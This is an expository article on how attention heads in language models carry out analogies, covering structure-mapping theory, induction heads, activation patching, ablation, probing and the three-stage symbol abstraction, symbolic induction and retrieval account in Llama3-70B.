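# How Attention Heads in Language Models Carry Out Analogies

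## What must a model do to complete an analogy?

An analogy is a comparison based on relations. An atom and the solar system look nothing alike, but electrons go round a nucleus as planets go round the sun, and that shared relation is enough for people to apply what they know about one to the other. People use analogies to teach, to argue and to solve new problems by drawing on old ones. Large language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, can also complete many analogies, but researchers disagree about how to interpret that ability. Gentner (2025) recounts in *Analogy* that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems in 2023, but a year later Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on similar problems that were absent from the training data.

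Those models are old, but judging a model by its answers alone is still unreliable. A model that outputs the right word may have worked out the relation, or it may be repeating an answer from its training text. Interpretability researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes before it outputs an answer, and try to find the few components that produce the answer. In research on analogies, most of those components are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. A small set of components that together produce one behaviour is called a circuit.

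### Three kinds of problem

A proportional analogy is a four-term problem of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, use the example "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which a model should continue with "George Orwell". To solve it by analogy, the model has to infer the relation "author of" from the first pair and apply it to *1984*. But it may also answer "George Orwell" simply because it associates him with *1984*, without using the first pair. Lee and colleagues therefore excluded every analogy that a model still got right after they deleted "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair. They also excluded cases where the model could not name both authors when asked directly, since a failure there might only show that it did not know the books.

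Such problems have a long history in language technology. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes the method that made them popular. Each word has a fixed vector (a list of numbers), and the solver computes *c* − *a* + *b* and picks the word with the nearest vector. The method worked less well than its fame suggests, because the nearest word was often *b* or *c* unless the programmer excluded *a*, *b* and *c* from the candidates. A present-day language model instead receives the whole sentence, and any computation on the four terms happens in its layers.

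An identity rule is a pattern that depends only on which items are the same. Here is one, with words picked arbitrarily:

```
lamp   river   lamp
stone  piano   stone
cloud  fork    ?
```

The answer is "cloud", because the complete lines follow the ABA rule, in which the first and third items match. Under the ABB rule, the lines would read "lamp river river" and "stone piano piano", and the answer would be "fork". In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave prompts of this kind to Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each prompt had two complete examples, with no token in common, before the query. They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary so that it could use only the pattern of sameness, not anything it had learned about lamps or pianos. The model got 95% of the problems right. Marcus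 and colleagues tested rule learning in seven-month-old infants in 1999, and psychologists have used tasks of this sort to argue that human thought involves symbols.

It is debatable whether ABA counts as an analogy. Petersen and colleagues classify such strings as symbolic analogies, but they doubt that solving them shows any understanding of language. The pattern is a very minimal form of analogy, with very little else mixed in.

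The story analogy is the opposite on both counts. Lee and colleagues pair "missing a train but encountering a dear friend" with "getting injured but coming back stronger". The two share almost no words, yet in both a misfortune leads to something good. In the test, a model reads a source story and chooses between a story with the same structure and a distractor that shares many of the source's nouns.

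### What makes two situations analogous

Most of this research borrows from a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) separates attributes, which describe one object, as in LARGE(x), from relations, which connect two or more objects, as in COLLIDE(x, y). To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects of a familiar domain (the base) with objects of the domain that needs explaining (the target), drops the attributes, and tries to carry the relations across. If *R*(*b*₁, *b*₂) holds in the base, and *b*₁ is paired with *t*₁ and *b*₂ with *t*₂, the person infers *R*(*t*₁, *t*₂). For example, a person who compares the atom to the solar system infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. Similarly, the analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with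 200, because only the relation "twice as great" counts.

The pairing should also be one-to-one, so that each element of one situation has a single partner in the other. Gentner's 2025 article lists this among the hallmarks of analogy, along with what psychologists call parallel connectivity, which means that when two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. Neither rule is absolute. The 1983 paper already allowed exceptions to one-to-one mapping, and Petersen and colleagues describe a rival account, from Holyoak and Thagard, that treats it as one pressure among several. Matching elements by relational role is called structural alignment. An item's relational role is the place it fills in a relation, whatever the item itself is. *Persuasion* and *1984* both fill the place of the book in "author of". The last word of both "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" is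 "lamp", but it fills the A place in the first sequence and the B place in the second.

The theory has one more principle, systematicity, which is that people prefer to carry over systems of connected relations, usually linked by a higher-order relation such as cause. They carry over "more massive than" from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron because mass is connected to attraction and orbits, but they don't carry over "hotter than". An identity rule contains only one relation, sameness, and the Austen problem contains only one, authorship, so systematicity plays no role in either. Only the story task comes close to testing it. A model could complete the other two every time and still be poor at carrying over connected knowledge, which in Gentner's view is what an analogy conveys.

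### Align, infer, retrieve

Dividing the work into operations makes it easier to compare studies that use such different problems. Sternberg did this for people in 1977, as Gentner describes in her article, by breaking four-term analogies into encoding, inference, mapping, application and response. A coarser division is enough for language models. The model has to align the items by their relational roles, infer what the query requires, and retrieve the token that answers it.

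In the ABA problem, aligning means detecting that the last word of each complete line repeats the first, so both fill the A place. This matches "lamp" with "stone" and "river" with "piano". In the query, "cloud" comes first and takes the A place, while "fork" takes the B place. Inferring means determining that the missing word is an A, since both complete lines end in one. At this point the model has the missing word's role but not the word itself. Retrieving means finding the word that fills the A place in the query, "cloud", and raising its score. Under ABB, the alignment and the inferred role change, but retrieval works the same way and raises the score of "fork".

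In the analogy with *Persuasion* and Jane Austen, the operations depend on each other more. Only their positions in the sentence mark *Persuasion* and *1984* as counterparts. A model needs knowledge from training to treat them as two books in an author relation, and it can hardly assign the roles before it has some idea of the relation. Inferring then means working out that the answer is whoever wrote *1984*. That answer, Orwell, is not in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) calls such tasks abstractive and gives the example of matching countries to their capitals, where the answer for "Egypt" is "Cairo". It calls a task extractive when the answer is already in the input, as "cloud" is. Retrieval in the ABA problem can therefore mean copying from the right place, while retrieval in the Austen problem has to use information about Orwell stored in the model's weights, so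 a finding about one may not apply to the other.

The story task consists almost entirely of alignment. After aligning the source with the two candidates, the model only has to output the label of the better match.

Psychologists mostly use "retrieve" differently, to mean recalling an earlier case from memory that might serve as the base of an analogy. People are bad at this when the old and new cases look different. In the proportional and ABA problems, the base case is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall one.

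The division into align, infer and retrieve is a framework that fits some studies' findings better than others. Yang and colleagues report three groups of heads in Llama3-70B that match it closely, in early, middle and late layers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller transformers from scratch on nearly the same task and found two stages. Heads in an early layer pick up the rule from the example, and then a rule-dependent rotation of the vector at the last position brings either the A word or the B word into the part of the vector that drives the output, so inferring and retrieving are not separate stages in these models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a different two-part division. The alignment is in the embeddings, the vectors assigned to entities before any layer acts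 on them, and attention then helps to apply the mapping to a particular entity. Petersen and colleagues point out that the component processes of human analogy depend on each other and can run at the same time, so human analogy gives no reason to expect tidier stages in models.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector at each position, called the residual stream, then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but all the layers communicate through it. Information that an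 early layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, so a much later layer can use it. The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it can hold different kinds of information, such as a token's identity and its role, in separate subspaces.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. To complete the ABA problem, the model must give "cloud" a higher logit than "fork".

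Each layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on every position separately. The attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of a number of heads that run in parallel. Write *x*ᵢ for the residual stream at position *i*. A head multiplies it by one learned matrix to get a query, *q*ᵢ = *W*_Q *x*ᵢ, and multiplies the residual stream at each available position *j* by another to get a key, *k*ⱼ = *W*_K *x*ⱼ. The products of query and keys determine how much attention position *i* pays to position *j*:

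$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\,(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to one. A language model of this type attends only to the current position and earlier ones, never ahead. The head then gathers a value vector, *W*_V *x*ⱼ, from each position in proportion to its weight, passes the sum through an output matrix *W*_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*:

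$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from there. A head therefore need not copy the kind of information it matched on. For example, it might attend from one "lamp" to an earlier "lamp" because the tokens are the same, yet copy only the fact that the earlier one stood first in its line, not the word itself. Much of the account of ABA depends on this possibility.

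The heads in a layer also add their outputs independently of one another, so researchers can swap out a single head's output (patching) or delete it (ablation) and see how the logits change.

### The induction head, and where it falls short

Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers learn to repeat patterns, and they called the heads that do this "induction heads". These heads follow the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], which means that if B came after A earlier in the text, they predict B after another A. *Slot Machines* (2026) gives the example of a text that contains "John Smith". When "John" appears again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely.

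This takes two heads in different layers. At each position, the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token. At "Smith", it therefore adds to the residual stream that the previous token was "John". At the second "John", the induction head in the later layer forms a query from "John". Its keys contain what the earlier head wrote, so the query best matches the key at "Smith", which followed the first "John". The induction head copies "Smith" forward, which raises the logit for "Smith". A model with a single layer cannot do this because its keys would not contain anything about the previous token.

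Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the idea into a test that works on models of any size. They feed a model a random sequence of tokens, repeated, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the test shows that the rule holds whatever A and B are, and in that limited sense an induction head is already abstract.

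An induction head is still unsuited to analogies. In the Austen prompt, the last words are "is to", and the earlier "is to" came before "Jane", so the head would make "Jane" more likely, which is the wrong author. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or names instead of single tokens. Models rely on these heads for tasks such as translating a word. On the Austen prompt, they would presumably just copy the full name "Jane Austen".

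An induction head fails more completely on the ABA problem. The query's last word, "fork", has not occurred before, so the head has no earlier copy to match. Elhage and colleagues report that an induction head in this situation attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. Yang and colleagues' prompts end in a separator mark, but the head still fails. If the same mark stands between the items of each line, it has several earlier copies, and the words that follow them are "river", "lamp", "piano", "stone" and "fork". The right answer, "cloud", is not among them because it opens its line.

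Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads perform a fuzzy induction, in which the earlier A and B need only resemble the present ones. Resemblance in meaning doesn't help here because the words are arbitrary. "Fork" shares a role with "river" and "piano", but a head can match on roles only if some earlier component has written them into the residual stream. Yang and colleagues attribute this step to what they call symbol abstraction heads. Even then, plain copying would produce the wrong word. A head that matched the query's roles against the complete lines would attend to the items that finished them, "lamp" and "stone", and would promote those words. To arrive at "cloud", the model has to carry forward the role without the word that filled it, and then look up which word fills that role in the query.

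## How do researchers find the heads that matter?

A large language model has thousands of attention heads, and nothing marks the few that help complete an analogy. Researchers look for them mainly with activation patching, in which they replace an activation (the numbers a component outputs) with the one from a run on a different prompt and measure how the answer changes. They also remove heads altogether or try to work out what the heads' output contains. All these methods can mislead, so most studies combine several.

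### Choosing a pair of prompts

Activation patching uses two prompts and three runs of the model. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both and saves the activations from the first. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

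The components that activation patching can find depend on which prompts researchers compare. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that pairing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing an English prompt with an Italian one locates those that track the language. Patching misses components that do the same thing for both prompts. For example, with one prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and another about which country Joe Biden leads, it finds the components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that make the model answer with a country.

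For the ABA task, Yang and colleagues use a pair that would look like this with the words from the earlier example:

```
first prompt              second prompt
lamp   river  lamp        river  lamp   lamp
stone  piano  stone       piano  stone  stone
cloud  fork   ?           fork   cloud  ?
```

The first prompt follows ABA and the second follows ABB, but the right answer to both is "cloud". A researcher can patch a head's output from the second run into the first. If the head carries the answer word, nothing should change, because both answers are the same. If it carries the role of the missing word, which is B in the second prompt, the model should shift towards "fork", the B word in the first prompt. Since "fork" is not the answer to either prompt, a head can hardly cause this shift by copying the answer.

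A second pair of prompts tests whether a head carries the answer word itself. Both prompts follow ABA, but the query is "cloud fork" in one and "fork cloud" in the other. The missing word fills the A role in both, so a head that carries only the role has no effect here. A head that carries the answer word shifts the model's answer from "cloud" to "fork".

Even the first pair differs in more than role. The A word comes first and the B word second in every line, so a head that encoded only "second word in the line" would also pass the test. Separating role from position would require prompts in which a word's role doesn't follow from its place in the line.

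### Scoring a patch

Yang and colleagues score each patch with a measure that Wang and colleagues developed in 2022. Write ℓ for a logit in the ordinary run and ℓ* for the same logit after the patch. "Old" is the answer the model should give without the patch, and "new" is the answer the patch should produce if the hypothesis is right:

$$s = (\ell^{*}_{\text{new}} - \ell^{*}_{\text{old}}) - (\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

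This is the causal mediation score. The invented logits below illustrate it, with "cloud" as the old answer and "fork" as the new one.

| Run | "fork" | "cloud" | "fork" minus "cloud" | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 11.0 | 14.0 | −3.0 | |
| Head 1 patched | 13.0 | 12.5 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| Head 2 patched | 11.2 | 13.8 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| Head 3 patched | 13.0 | 16.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

Patching head 1 changes the answer. Head 2 also has a positive score, but the model still outputs "cloud", so a positive score means that the patch moves the model towards the new answer, not necessarily that the answer changes. Patching head 3 raises both words equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A score is negative if the patch makes the model favour the old answer even more. Yang and colleagues set negative scores to zero in their charts, so a head whose patch moves the model away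 from the new answer looks the same as a head with no effect.

Other studies measure the change in an answer's probability instead, and this can alter the ranking of heads. If "fork" and "cloud" were the only candidates, head 2's shift of 0.4 would raise the probability of "fork" from about 5% to 7%. If the gap had started at −0.2, the same shift would raise it from about 45% to 55%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics and ways of corrupting a prompt and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

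### From layers to single heads

Researchers usually start with whole layers and then narrow down to individual heads. Yang and colleagues first patched the combined output of a layer's attention heads and MLP at one position at a time. This showed at which words and in which layers the role and the answer word made a difference. They then patched individual heads at those positions. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend working from coarse to fine, and they mention fast approximations for models too large to test exhaustively.

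Patching a whole layer and patching its heads one at a time can give different results. If ten heads in a layer each carry a tenth of the signal, patching the layer has a large effect, but patching any one head has almost none. A search over single heads is therefore more likely to find computation that is concentrated in a few heads.

Researchers also use the position of the patch to classify heads. Yang and colleagues call a head a symbol abstraction head if it scores highly on the role pair at the last word of the complete lines. A symbolic induction head scores highly on the same pair at the end of the prompt, and a retrieval head scores highly there on the word pair. The names describe what the heads are supposed to do, but a head gets its name by passing one of these tests, and showing that it performs that function requires further evidence.

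Researchers also need to consider a component's depth when they interpret patching results. A late component's saved activation reflects what earlier components computed in that run, so patching it can change the answer even if the computation that solves the analogy happened ten layers earlier.

Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two directions of patching between an intact prompt and a corrupted one on which the model fails. Patching an activation from the intact run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. If the answer requires both head A and head B, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring either one works, and corrupting only one does no harm. A study that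 patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

Both of Yang and colleagues' prompts are intact, so their scores measure whether a head's output is sufficient to push the answer in the predicted direction. In a separate test, they remove the heads to see whether the model needs them.

### Does one head feed another?

Patching heads one by one identifies which heads affect the answer, but not how they connect to form a circuit. Head A might affect the answer only through head B, or it might affect the answer directly while B amplifies that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes only what one component receives from another.

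Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, used a version of it on problems in which a model derives a conclusion step by step from facts and rules. They run the intact prompt, but give the earlier head the activation it had on a corrupted prompt, and save what the later head outputs as a result. Call that output *ã*. Then they run the intact prompt again with everything normal except the later head, which they overwrite with *ã*. The strength of the link is the change in the probability of the right token *t*:

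$$S = f(p \mid a_{\text{later}} = \tilde{a})[t] - f(p)[t]$$

Here *f*(*p*)[*t*] is the probability the model gives to *t* after prompt *p*. A strongly negative *S* means the disturbance in the earlier head reached the answer through the later one. Components between the two heads may have passed the disturbance along, so this version shows that the later head depends on the earlier one, but not that the two are directly connected.

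Most of Yang and colleagues' evidence that their three groups of heads form a chain is less direct. The groups lie in successive layers, and each attends to the positions we would expect if they formed a chain.

### Removing heads

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head by replacing the head's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with the head's output on another prompt, which makes it a kind of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning as a head's output.

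An early attempt on Llama-7B-chat, a small model by today's standards, illustrates how little zero ablation reveals on its own. The puzzles were a simplified version of Copycat, a set of letter-string analogies that Douglas Hofstadter invented in the 1980s, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to?" The prompt showed two lists of digits with their reversals and then the list 4 5 6, so the next token should be "6". The experimenter first used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through the model into logits, as if it were the last layer's output. The "6" first appeared among the five most probable tokens at layer 16, with a probability of about 1%, and jumped to 74% at layer 17. The experimenter focused on layer 16 because the "6" first appeared there. Removing that layer's MLP changed little, but head 24 stood out when the experimenter zeroed the layer's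 32 heads one at a time. This head attended from the end of the prompt to the "6" in the query.

That head probably copies the answer. The attempt ended without showing how the model worked out that it had to reverse the list. A second prompt might have exposed heads that carry the rule if it had used the same digits but kept the example lists in their original order, with "4" as the answer. Zero ablation doesn't use a second prompt, so it can't separate a head that carries the rule from one that copies a digit or does something any text requires.

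Yang and colleagues used ablation on heads they had already ranked by causal mediation score. They removed the top head, then the top two, continuing until no heads were left, and tracked the probability of the right answer on 20 new prompts. In a control run, for each head on the list, they instead removed the lowest-scoring head from the same layer. The probability dropped sharply much sooner in the main run, so the damage depended on which heads they removed and not just on how many.

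This control is useful but lenient, because the lowest-scoring heads may do little on any task. It also doesn't rule out that the top heads matter for language in general. Nguyen and colleagues checked for that in their own study by disabling the heads they had found and testing the model on other benchmarks. Scores on logical deduction fell sharply, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly.

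### When other components make up for the loss

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an old model whose circuits researchers know unusually well. After a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should output "Mary". Much of the signal for that name comes from three heads called name movers. Yet removing them only shrinks the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

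To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's importance with and without the name movers, then rank heads by how much their importance grows when the name movers are removed. Their ranking placed a backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model and 50% for a random ranking. However, researchers have to know the main heads before they can look for backups this way.

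Whether such heads really are backups is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time and simply oppose it less when its signal weakens. To test this they adjusted the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Let λ = 1 stand for the normal signal, λ = 0 for none, and λ = −1 for the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later component *r* followed a straight line:

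$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative slope γ, so it contributes more to the right answer as λ falls. The contribution of a backup that switched on when needed would stay flat and then rise. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the GPT-2 name circuit also fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

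The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components and within the normal range of signals, but it may not cover everything that happens after an ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the release of heads that suppress copying from the response of all other components. When ten heads were missing from GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of compensation. But they include everything outside two groups of heads, so their response could come from counterweights as well as backups. Either way, in a study of analogies, a head may be important in the intact model even if the model still answers correctly after that head is ablated.

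### Activations the model would never produce

Patching and ablation can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's normal activations all lie within a circle of radius *r* around the origin, the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both normal. But a patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.4*r* from the origin. Grant and colleagues also found that three methods researchers use on real language models shift activations away from their normal values.

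The displacement is harmless if later layers ignore it. Worse, it can activate a pathway that plays no part in normal processing, so that the model gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason. The experiment then seems to confirm the hypothesis.

Yang and colleagues swap a head's whole output between two ordinary prompts, which is one of the milder interventions. The swapped output comes from a real run, so only its combination with the rest of the other run may be unusual. Heimersheim and Nanda also expect patching to disturb a model less than zero or mean ablation does.

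Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones, but it applies to methods that learn which part of an activation to patch, and they call it an initial step. Ordinary patching can use a simpler check. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for a different kind of model, records each component's normal range and flags patched activations that fall too far outside it. It treats a flagged patch as suspicious if its effect is also large. Important heads also have large effects, so a flag is a reason to repeat the test with another pair of prompts rather than discard the head.

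### Blocking attention between words

In attention knockout, researchers prevent one position from attending to another, rather than changing a head's output directly. No head in the chosen layers can then carry information directly between the two positions. Lee and colleagues tested analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They blocked the last word from attending to *Persuasion*, Jane Austen, "as" or *1984*, one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed.

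The researchers blocked a fifth of the model's layers at a time, all neighbouring, which would be eight layers in a 40-layer model. If they had blocked only one layer, the same information could have got through in the next. Blocking several layers makes the result less precise, because it identifies only a stretch of layers and a word, and any of the heads in that stretch may be responsible.

The method also misses indirect routes. Blocking *Persuasion* had little effect, perhaps because the vector at "Jane Austen" already contained what the model needed from the book's title by the time the last word attended to it. And because attention weights must add up to one, blocking one word increases the weight on the others, which can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

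When the model's original answer was wrong, Lee and colleagues counted any change in its output as an effect. This measure shows that the blocked word influenced the answer, but it is weaker than accuracy because it counts a switch from one wrong name to another the same as a correction.

### Reading what a head carries

These interventions don't directly show what a head's output contains. The simplest clue is where the head attends, and Yang and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of their top heads to see whether those heads attended to the predicted words. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), notes that attention shows where information may come from and not always what that information is.

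A linear probe tests whether a head's activations contain a particular kind of information. The researcher collects the activations on labelled examples and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on every head in the model, using examples that paired a source story with either the analogous story or a distractor. Each probe predicted which one was present. If a probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the head's activations contain information that distinguishes analogous pairs from distractor pairs.

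Sawant and Krejčí raise the standard objection that information can be present in an activation without the model using it. Lee and colleagues' test has a further problem. Only the distractors share many nouns with the source story, so a probe could succeed by detecting shared words alone. Pairs that differ in structure but have the same amount of word overlap would provide better evidence.

In representational similarity analysis, researchers compare a head's outputs across many prompts and check whether the pattern of similarities fits a prediction, without training a classifier. If a head's output at the last word of a complete line represents roles, the output for "lamp" as an A should resemble the output for "stone" as an A more than the output for "lamp" as a B. If it represents words, the outputs for "lamp" should resemble each other whatever the word's role. Yang and colleagues compared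 outputs this way over 40 sets of words. The method can reveal a mixture of the two, which a yes-or-no probe for role would miss. But as with a probe, later layers may not use what the researcher finds.

Patchscopes turns an activation into words. The researcher takes the vector at some position, inserts it in place of a dummy word in a new prompt, and lets the model continue the text. Lee and colleagues used it to test whether the vector at "Jane Austen" contained the relation "author of". Their new prompt gave examples such as Japan and Tokyo with the label "capital of", and ended with *Persuasion* and the dummy word. They counted the relation as present if the model then produced the right label.

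The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the new prompt contains *Persuasion*. A model that can identify Jane Austen from the inserted vector could infer the relation from what it learned about the book in training, even if the vector contained no information about authorship. This might not explain why the relation appeared more often when the model had solved the analogy, since Lee and colleagues had checked that it could recall the facts in both cases.

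Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found the same weakness in tests of Patchscopes itself. In these tests, the model has to give facts such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 38% of the time with Patchscopes and 64% of the time when given only the original text, without the activations. Patchscopes scored lower even though its result counted as correct if any one of its many outputs contained the answer. Success on such a test is therefore weak evidence of what the activation holds.

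A text-only comparison of this kind is the most obvious safeguard. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports another from work in which familiar associations overrode the inserted vector, where adjusting the logits reduced the bias. The paper's own method proposes possible descriptions, then scores them against the activation. A researcher can keep the list of descriptions fixed, change only the activation, and check whether the chosen description changes too.

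### Testing the whole circuit

Once researchers have a set of heads, they usually test it by ablating everything else and checking whether the model behaves as before. If it does, they call the circuit faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists faithfulness as one of several requirements, along with completeness (the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes nothing superfluous). It also warns that the usual test can make a circuit look better than it is, because the test keeps all the outgoing connections of the chosen heads, including ones that nobody identified as part of the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness scores sometimes rank a worse circuit above a better one, even when both are the same size and come from the same search method.

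A more specific problem is the choice of prompts. As in many studies, Yang and colleagues patched only prompts that Llama3-70B answered correctly. This is reasonable, since a score that measures movement away from the right answer makes little sense if the model never preferred that answer. But it means the search uses no evidence from prompts the model got wrong.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested four circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, one found by hand and three by automated methods, by replacing everything else in the model with averages. When the full model was right, the circuits gave the same answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of prompts. When it was wrong, they gave the same answer on only 11.4% to 41.7% and mostly gave the correct name instead, so they cannot explain why the model made those mistakes.

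The gap on this task remained when Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with equally small margins. The comparison was needed because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where any disturbance can change the answer, and this could explain part of the gap. They then restored some of the heads that the hand-made circuit had left out, at 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The missing heads had helped the model choose a name, but a test on correct answers alone had given no reason to include them.

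Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring a circuit on right and wrong answers separately. In research on analogies, Lee and colleagues come closest to this. They sampled 500 analogies that each model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong, and ran their knockout and Patchscopes tests on both.

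## Which heads complete a pattern such as ABA?

The main evidence on the ABA problem comes from Yang and colleagues, who propose that Llama3-70B solves it in three stages, each using a different group of attention heads. The model has 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers), and fewer than 40 pass the final test for any one group. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covered only this model and this task. The June version, an extended version of the ICML paper, calls the model Llama-3.1 70B. It repeats the analysis with more prompts and stricter statistics, and adds twelve other models and two other kinds of analogy.

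### One prompt, three stages

The prompts have a caret between the items and another at the end. With the words from the earlier example, a prompt would look like this:

```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
stone ^ piano ^ stone
cloud ^ fork ^
```

The real prompts used random tokens, many of them word fragments such as "iac" and "ptest". The model can output "cloud" only after information about the pattern reaches the last caret.

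At the second "lamp", a symbol abstraction head in an early layer forms a query from the word and compares it with the keys of the earlier words. The first "lamp" matches, so the head attends to it. According to Yang and colleagues, the head then copies that word's place in the line, not the word itself. The vector at the second "lamp" now encodes that this word repeats the first item, which makes it an A. The head does the same at the second "stone", so the two complete lines end in different words that are both marked as A. In an ABB line such as "lamp river river", the head would attend from the second "river" to the first and copy "second place", which marks a B.

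A symbolic induction head in a middle layer attends from the final caret to the last word of each complete line, the second "lamp" and the second "stone", and copies the mark that the symbol abstraction heads left there. The vector at the caret then contains the prediction that the next word is an A, but not yet which word that is.

An ordinary induction head finds where to copy from by matching the preceding token. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads mostly match position in the line rather than the role of the preceding item. After two words of the query, they attend to the third words of the earlier lines. ABA and ABB problems can't separate these two cues, so the researchers also used the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. For example, the fourth item of AABA and the third item of ABCB both follow a B but are in different positions. The similarities among the heads'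 queries and keys correlated much more strongly with a grouping by position (0.63 and 0.73) than with a grouping by preceding role (0.33 and 0.29).

A retrieval head also operates at the final caret, but in a later layer, when the vector there already contains the prediction "A". The head forms its query from that prediction, and the keys at "cloud" and "fork" contain the roles of those words. The query matches the key at "cloud", and this time the head copies the word itself, which raises the logit of "cloud". Under ABB, the prediction would be "B" and the head would attend to "fork".

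| Head | Position where it works | Attends to | Adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction (early layers) | second "lamp", second "stone" | first "lamp", first "stone" | this word is an A |
| Symbolic induction (middle layers) | final caret | second "lamp", second "stone" | the next word is an A |
| Retrieval (late layers) | final caret | "cloud" | "cloud" |

The last stage only works if "cloud" already has an A mark. A symbol abstraction head can't have added that mark by matching, because "cloud" occurs only once. Yang and colleagues assume that the model binds each role to its word by adding a vector for the role at the word's position. Feng and Steinhardt described a similar mechanism in 2024 for linking entities to their attributes. But Yang and colleagues did not test how "cloud" gets its mark in the ABA task, and the model could mark it as an A because it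 comes first in its line.

Some of these names have other meanings elsewhere. In research on long prompts, a "retrieval head" copies details from far back in the text when the model looks up a fact there, and the definition doesn't involve a predicted role. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) uses "abstraction head" for the mechanism that lets a model with as few as two layers learn a template and produce output that fits it.

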